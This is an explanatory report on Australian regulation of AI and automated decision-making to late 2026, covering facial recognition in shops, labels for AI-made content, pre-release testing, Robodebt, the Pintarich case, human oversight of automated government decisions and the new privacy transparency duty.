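Parliament passed the Identity Verification Services Act in December 2023. The Act gave the federal services a legal basis and mostly confined them to checking that people are who they claim to be, but it does not govern cameras in shops. In 2023 the government also committed to new privacy protections for facial recognition and a "fair and reasonable" test for the use of personal information. According to LSJ's 2026 article *When is facial recognition technology lawful*, the government had yet to implement either.

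The existing Privacy Act therefore applied when Bunnings, Australia's largest hardware retailer, scanned customers' faces in a trial from 2018 to 2021. The Privacy Commissioner ruled in 2024 that the trial had breached the Act. Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal and won in part on 4 February 2026 (Klimt, Brown and Suzuki, 2026, *Bunnings "wins" appeal on Facial Recognition Technology*). The Act normally requires consent to collect biometric data, but it has exceptions for some serious threats and serious wrongdoing. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* points out that the official guidelines had illustrated one exception with a threatened outbreak of infectious disease, which is very different from theft and abuse in a shop.

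According to the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the tribunal still found that Bunnings had failed to inform customers properly and should have done a formal, documented risk assessment. The Privacy Commissioner had also ruled against the retailer Kmart in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)* (Kind, 2025), a decision still under review.

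Bunnings announced on 1 December 2026 that it would bring facial recognition to most of its Australian stores, starting in South Australia in February 2027. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the system will compare every visitor with a watchlist of known offenders and delete the data within two seconds if there is no match. Bunnings recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive or violent incidents in its stores in 2025–26. Critics told Information Age that the scans treat every customer as a suspect and that the company could later use them to monitor employees.

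The OAIC's July 2026 guidance, *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*, states that Australian law requires "a precautionary approach" to the technology. In practice, a company must assess the risks and tell people before it starts scanning, but it does not need anybody's permission. The Law Council had wanted the specific law to come before high-risk uses. The Bunnings case also shows how slow detect and respond can be, since the final ruling came more than four years after the company's facial recognition trial ended.

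Police use of facial recognition is growing too. Western Australia is trialling live facial recognition in public places, including central Perth (Kelly, 2026, *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*). The European Act bans police from using it in real time in public places except for listed purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack, and these uses generally need authorisation beforehand. That ban would not cover a shop like Bunnings. The Act classes most other identification of people at a distance as high-risk, and European data protection law also restricts it.

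### Labels for AI-made content

The Law Council's most specific proposal for a new rule was a duty to label AI content. Under paragraph 80, those who create and use AI systems would have to disclose that content comes from AI, naming the system where possible, with a label that is hard to remove. In some contexts they would also disclose who made the content and who spread it. The Law Council considered this a minimum step that the government should commit to immediately, leaving the details to consultation. It offered as a model Article 52 of the European draft, which required disclosure of deepfakes, with exceptions for law enforcement and for artistic and other expression.

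A scammer who ignores the law on fraud will also ignore a duty to label AI-generated content. The duty is more likely to work if it applies to the company that makes the voice-cloning tool, which can build an inaudible mark into every recording. Even then, the victim's phone would have to check for the mark, and the scammer could switch to a tool without one. Labels are more useful when the publisher is easy to identify, as with a political party's advertisement. They are less useful in court, because a missing label does not prove that a recording is real. The Law Council feared that juries would start to doubt genuine recordings.

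In January 2024 the Australian Government promised talks with industry, but only on voluntary labels in high-risk settings, a limit that would probably exclude an ordinary voice-cloning app. The abandoned guardrails would have made some disclosure compulsory. Australia still has no general duty to label AI-made content. The final European Act requires developers to mark artificial content so that software can detect it, and requires organisations that publish deepfakes to disclose that they are artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act set August 2026 as the start date for these rules.

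Australia's Criminal Code Amendment (Deepfake Sexual Material) Act 2024 made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes of adults without their consent. This follows the Law Council's view, in paragraph 79, that the problem with a deepfake is its purpose and use, not the technology behind it.

### Testing before release

Some contributors to the submission wanted a gatekeeper to check AI software before its release. The Law Council compared this with the car industry, where vehicles reach the public only after extensive design, testing and approval. In paragraph 158, it suggested that the government consider formal AI testing by an independent specialist body. Its main example of what can go wrong without such testing was Robodebt. The system produced many errors in a limited release in July 2016, but the government launched it fully in September without a proper evaluation. Testing would have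 helped only if someone had the power to stop the launch.

Cars are also easier to test than language models. A car has a known purpose, but people can use the same model to write poems or assess loan applications, and the developer may change it every few weeks. Weatherall and colleagues noted that most software has no established history of safety testing, and that Australia lacks the network of standards and testing bodies that the European Act depends on. The closest Australian equivalent is the third-party evaluation in the November 2026 plan, which covers only frontier developers.

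## Human rights and automated government decisions

The Law Council of Australia's most detailed demands concerned government's own use of automated decision-making. It noted in paragraph 106 that new federal statutes were increasingly letting senior officials arrange for computer programs to exercise their powers. It accepted that automation could make government faster and more consistent, but wanted Parliament to hold these systems to human rights standards and to the ordinary rules of administrative law, which require official decisions to be lawful, fair, rational and transparent.

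### Treaties without a charter

Australia is a party to the seven main United Nations human rights treaties, including those on civil and political rights, racial discrimination and the rights of people with disabilities. The treaties bind Australia under international law, but nobody can sue in an Australian court for breach of one unless Parliament has put the right into a statute. Parliament has done this for some rights, mostly in discrimination law, but Australia has no federal charter covering the rest.

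In paragraphs 30 and 31, the Law Council called compliance with human rights treaties essential and thought it appropriate to judge all government legislation, policy and practice against them. Because Australia has no federal human rights charter, this is mainly an instruction to policymakers. Anyone who introduces a federal bill must explain whether it is compatible with the treaties, but an agency can often start using new software without a bill, as the government did with Robodebt.

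The Law Council suggested in paragraph 131 that, until Australia has a charter, it may be appropriate to present these concerns as harm minimisation, which means looking at how AI could hurt people and regulating to reduce that harm. This will often produce the same rules as a human rights approach, but not always. Suppose a fraud-detection program saves $50 million a year but wrongly suspends 200 people's payments. Someone who wants to minimise total harm might accept that, especially if the savings pay for other welfare. Under a human rights approach, each of the 200 would still have a claim to a fair process.

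The lack of a charter also affects privacy law. European courts interpret the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, in light of fundamental rights. The Law Council argued in paragraph 159 that this makes the GDPR wider and more protective in effect than Australian privacy law. Copying European wording into the Privacy Act might therefore provide less protection than it appears to.

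### Algorithmic bias

The Law Council quoted Justice Melissa Perry of the Federal Court, who pointed out that programmers can unknowingly build biased assumptions into a system or phrase a question in a biased way, and that machine learning can then reinforce the bias. For instance, if an agency has investigated one suburb more than others, its records will show more fraud there, and a model trained on those records will flag that suburb for further investigation.

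In paragraph 128, the Law Council proposed risk management, with safeguards for both data quality and human bias. It added that what counts as fair depends on the context. That is true, but it leaves others to decide which measure of fairness to use. A fraud model can have the same overall accuracy for two groups and still accuse innocent people in one of them twice as often.

People usually cannot tell that a system has made a wrong decision about them. In paragraph 130 of its submission, the Law Council doubted that merely telling consumers that AI is being used would do much to help those it harms.

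### What Robodebt did

Robodebt shows that a system can treat one group unfairly without any machine learning. Welfare payments depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but tax office records generally gave totals for longer periods, often a whole year. Robodebt's software spread each total evenly across the fortnights and compared the results with the income the person had reported. If they differed and the person did not prove the average wrong, the agency could use it to calculate a debt. This worked tolerably for people with steady wages but badly for those who moved in and out of work, as many welfare recipients do.

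A woman might be unemployed for 13 fortnights, truthfully report no income, and then earn $26,000 in the next 13. The software would treat her as having earned $1,000 in every fortnight of the year. If that income would have reduced her benefit by $500 a fortnight, she would receive a notice for 13 times $500, or $6,500, even though she owed nothing.

When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in 2021, he put the unlawful claims against about 433,000 people at a total of at least $1.76 billion.

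Catherine Holmes, who led the royal commission, made two recommendations on automation. The first (17.1) was that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, under which people would have a clear way to seek review, agencies would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. The second (17.2) was that it consider creating a body, or expanding an existing one, to monitor and audit automated decisions. iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the first recommendation, though this commits it only to considering a framework.

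### A letter that was not a decision

The Law Council also cited *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) as a reason for better regulation. In 2014 a tax officer entered details into a computer system, which generated a letter to a taxpayer named Pintarich. The letter offered to accept a lump sum of about $839,000, which it described as including interest. Pintarich paid it. The tax office then asked for more than $300,000 in interest and argued that it had never decided to waive it.

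Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision generally requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and that no officer had gone through that process about the interest. Justice Duncan Kerr dissented, partly because he thought the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with how agencies now work.

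The case matters because tribunals generally review only decisions, as do courts under the main federal statute on judicial review. If a computer's letter is not a decision, the person who receives it may have nothing to challenge, and an agency may be able to disown a letter that someone has relied on. Parliament can prevent this by providing that a computer's decision counts as an official's. Social security law already did this, so the woman's debt notice was probably reviewable. The danger is greater where an agency automates its letters without such a provision.

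### The reforms, applied to one debt notice

In paragraph 109 the Law Council repeated the reforms it had proposed in 2022: an audit of all current and planned government systems, express statutory authority for automation, and seven requirements for every statute that gives such authority. The requirements also apply when software only assists an official. Had they been in force, they would have affected the woman's notice as follows:

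| Reform | What the agency would have had to do |
|---|---|
| Audit of government systems | Reveal to the auditors that it averaged income, or planned to |
| Express authority | Identify a section that allowed a computer to raise the debt |
| 1. Consistent powers and standard wording | Keep to the types of power that Parliament generally lets computers exercise |
| 2. Suitability assessment | Check before the launch whether averaging suited people with irregular incomes |
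| 3. Continuing governance | Have a team from several disciplines test and audit the software and report on it |
| 4. Publication | Publish the assessment, with enough detail to show how the software produced lawful debts |
| 5. Notice | Tell her that software had played a significant part |
| 6. Reasons | Explain, if she asked, that it had assumed $1,000 a fortnight, and keep a record of every step |
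| 7. Review | Offer a review, preferably by a person within the agency, and tell her about it |

Express authority to automate decisions would have made little difference. Social security law already allowed computers to make decisions, but that did not make incorrect debts lawful.

If the agency had given reasons for its decision, the woman could have seen at once that it had attributed a wage to her for months when she had no job. That would have helped her most, but publishing the method would have done more for everyone else, because welfare lawyers could have compared it with the statute before the agency sent out hundreds of thousands of notices.

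An agency can ignore an internal suitability assessment, which limits its value as a safeguard. The Robodebt royal commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that income averaging did not comply with social security law, but the scheme still went ahead.

Individual review has limits too. Tribunal members set aside debts based on averaging, but the agency did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each successful review removed one debt, and the scheme continued.

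### Human oversight and a supervisory body

The Law Council wanted a human to scrutinise automated conclusions properly, partly so that those conclusions would count as decisions in law. It also wanted humans to be able to intervene in any system that directly affects individual rights. But an official who had to approve 400 notices in an eight-hour day would have 72 seconds for each, which leaves little time for proper scrutiny. In *Automated Decision Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a submission to the privacy regulator, the Law Council warns that organisations may add nominal human oversight to systems that in practice determine the outcome, and recommends looking at substance over form.

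Human overseers also need the power to change the result. Kate Chaney, an independent MP, says in her statement *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that for most of a year an algorithm determined aged care funding and nobody could override its mistakes. She says the government allowed overrides after complaints, an Ombudsman's investigation and a revolt in the Senate, but only for results that were "clearly incorrect".

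The Law Council proposed regular random audits (paragraph 117), which are cheap and can be powerful. If a system is wrong in one case out of five, the chance that a random sample of 50 contains no errors is about one in 70,000. But the auditor must know what counts as an error. An auditor who checked only that Robodebt's software had divided the income correctly would have approved the woman's notice.

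That is a good reason to create the supervisory body proposed in recommendation 17.2, which the Law Council supported in paragraph 118. An outside body with its own lawyers could ask whether the rule itself was lawful, and could act on a pattern of tribunal losses that an agency preferred to ignore. The Law Council thought a wider AI regulator could do this work if it had enough funding. The regulator that the government proposed in November 2026 is for frontier developers, not for supervising automated government decisions.

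Review bodies will also need funding, because a right to review is worth less if the tribunal takes a year to hear the case. Boughey (2026) points out in *Administrative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that language models have greatly increased the workload of many courts, tribunals and complaints bodies.

### Reasons from opaque systems

Robodebt's reasoning was easy to explain because it was a short calculation. A machine-learning model may combine hundreds of pieces of information through millions of numbers that have no individual meaning. The Law Council still wanted every automated decision to be reducible to reasons a human could explain, with a full audit trail. In paragraph 113, it asked for a duty to avoid algorithms whose decision-making nobody can assess or test.

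An audit trail of such a model is easy to produce but almost useless to the person affected. It would list every calculation, but not the agency's reason for thinking she had been overpaid. Software can estimate which facts most influenced the result, or find the smallest change that would have reversed it. A language model can also write a fluent explanation, but the explanation may not match how the system reached its answer.

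In February 2025, the European Union's highest court ruled on the case of a woman in Austria who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The Law Council cites the ruling in its 2026 submission. The court held that people are entitled to an explanation they can understand and use to challenge the decision, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough. It suggested that describing how different personal data would have changed the result might be sufficient.

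Telling people what would have changed a decision may be enough for a phone company, which can largely choose its customers. A government agency has to show that it applied the statute, so "You would have had no debt if you had worked in a different industry" is not a lawful reason for a debt, even if it accurately describes the model.

Human minds are opaque too, and officials sometimes decide first and find reasons later. The law tolerates this because a tribunal can check an official's stated reasons against the evidence and the statute. The same check is possible when an agency's model flags a file and an official then obtains payslips and calculates the debt from them, but not when the model's score is the only evidence. The Law Council's requirement would therefore prevent opaque models from deciding most cases on their own, while allowing agencies to use them to choose which files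 to examine. That choice could still be biased, and the reasons for the final decision would not reveal it.

### Equal standards for government and business

In paragraph 99 the Law Council rejected a broad distinction between public and private uses of AI, because both can seriously affect people's rights. It added that different standards would cause confusion when companies perform government functions. Yet in paragraph 98 it recognised arguments for treating the two differently, such as the government's duty to give reasons. In paragraph 101 it wanted the government to be a role model. None of the seven requirements applies to a bank or an insurer acting on its own behalf.

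These positions are consistent if common standards are a minimum and government has further duties. A bank, like an agency, could tell people that software made a decision, explain the decision and offer a human review. But a bank doesn't need an Act of Parliament to refuse a loan, so requiring it to have express statutory authority would make no sense. Government should have the extra duties because it can compel people to deal with it, and the woman with the $6,500 notice, for example, cannot choose another welfare agency.

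The Law Council has since moved towards this view. In its 2026 submission, it wants government held to "a high standard" and private organisations held to comparable standards "as appropriate", taking account of the burden on business. It does not settle which duties should apply to both. A contractor that decides welfare claims should have the same duties as government for that work, because otherwise an agency could avoid them by outsourcing.

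### Courts

The Law Council opposed automated decision-making (ADM) and AI in courtrooms and the wider justice system, apart from automated transcription. Its main concern in paragraph 168 was software that uses historical data to predict what people will do. A sentencing judge is supposed to consider all the circumstances of the case, and a score based on other people's behaviour could distort that judgment. The Law Council also said ADM is inappropriate for decisions that could significantly affect individual liberties.

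That principle would rule out many automated decisions if it were applied outside the courts. Decisions about immigration detention are plainly decisions about liberty, but in paragraph 129 the Law Council referred to the need for transparency when they are automated, which assumes that the government will keep automating them. It did not explain why transparency is enough for detention when sentencing needs a human.

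The exclusion is also very wide, as it would cover even software that finds relevant documents or schedules hearings. Courts have since adopted narrower restrictions. The Supreme Court of New South Wales issued rules, in force from February 2025, that prohibit lawyers from using generative AI to write the content of affidavits but allow some other uses.

### Reform by December 2026

The federal framework for automated decision-making is still a plan. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public between November 2024 and January 2025 and received more than 40 submissions, which it promised to use in carrying out recommendation 17.1 (*Automated Decision-Making Reform*). In July 2026 the government made the framework one of its AI safety priorities (Pollock 2026, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*).

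Some of the Law Council's ideas have reached the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal bills. OPC's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) advises agencies that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under a statute. The statute must also nominate someone with ultimate responsibility, usually by treating the computer's decision as that person's own, which deals with the problem in *Pintarich*. The note also advises agencies to seek advice before they automate decisions that involve discretion. It is guidance for new legislation and has no legal force. It refers to "mandatory guardrails" for AI, which the government had abandoned three months earlier.

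Chaney introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 that would go much further. *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on the parliament-tracking website OPAX, has a machine-written summary that lists risk assessments, notices, explanations, human override for high-risk systems, a public register and audits by the Ombudsman. These measures are close to the Law Council's list. Private members' bills rarely pass without government support, and OPAX records no progress after the day of introduction.

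A narrower duty will take effect on 10 December 2026 under 2024 amendments to the Privacy Act. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026) sets out three conditions for it to apply. An organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making it. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to affect somebody's rights or interests significantly, and the program must use that person's personal information.

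The organisation's privacy policy must then state the kinds of information such programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help make. The duty covers federal agencies and most larger businesses, and it can apply to ordinary software even when a person makes the final decision, as HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains. The regulator published supporting material on 30 September.

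The woman with the debt notice would gain little from the new duty. She might learn from the privacy policy that the agency uses income records in a program that helps to identify debts, but the duty would give her no right to be told about her own case, receive an explanation or challenge the result. The Law Council of Australia expects many organisations to publish only a generic sentence. By contrast, Western Australia's privacy law has since July 2026 required the bodies it covers to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain them on request and let people ask for human intervention.

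Even basic disclosure would be an improvement. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 federal agencies with statutory authority to use ADM. Only 17% disclosed that they used it in the information they must publish under freedom of information law. Another 9% probably used it without disclosing it there, and the OAIC could not tell whether the remaining 74% used it. The Law Council describes that last group as agencies that had not disclosed their use, but some of them may not use ADM. This uncertainty is a good argument for the audit that the Law Council first proposed in 2022.

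In August 2026 the government released draft legislation for further privacy reform, including the "fair and reasonable" test it had promised in 2023 and a right for people to have their personal information erased, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (2026). A federal human rights charter looks more distant. In May 2024 Parliament's human rights committee recommended a Human Rights Act that would let people take federal agencies to court for breaching their rights, but Parliament has not passed one.
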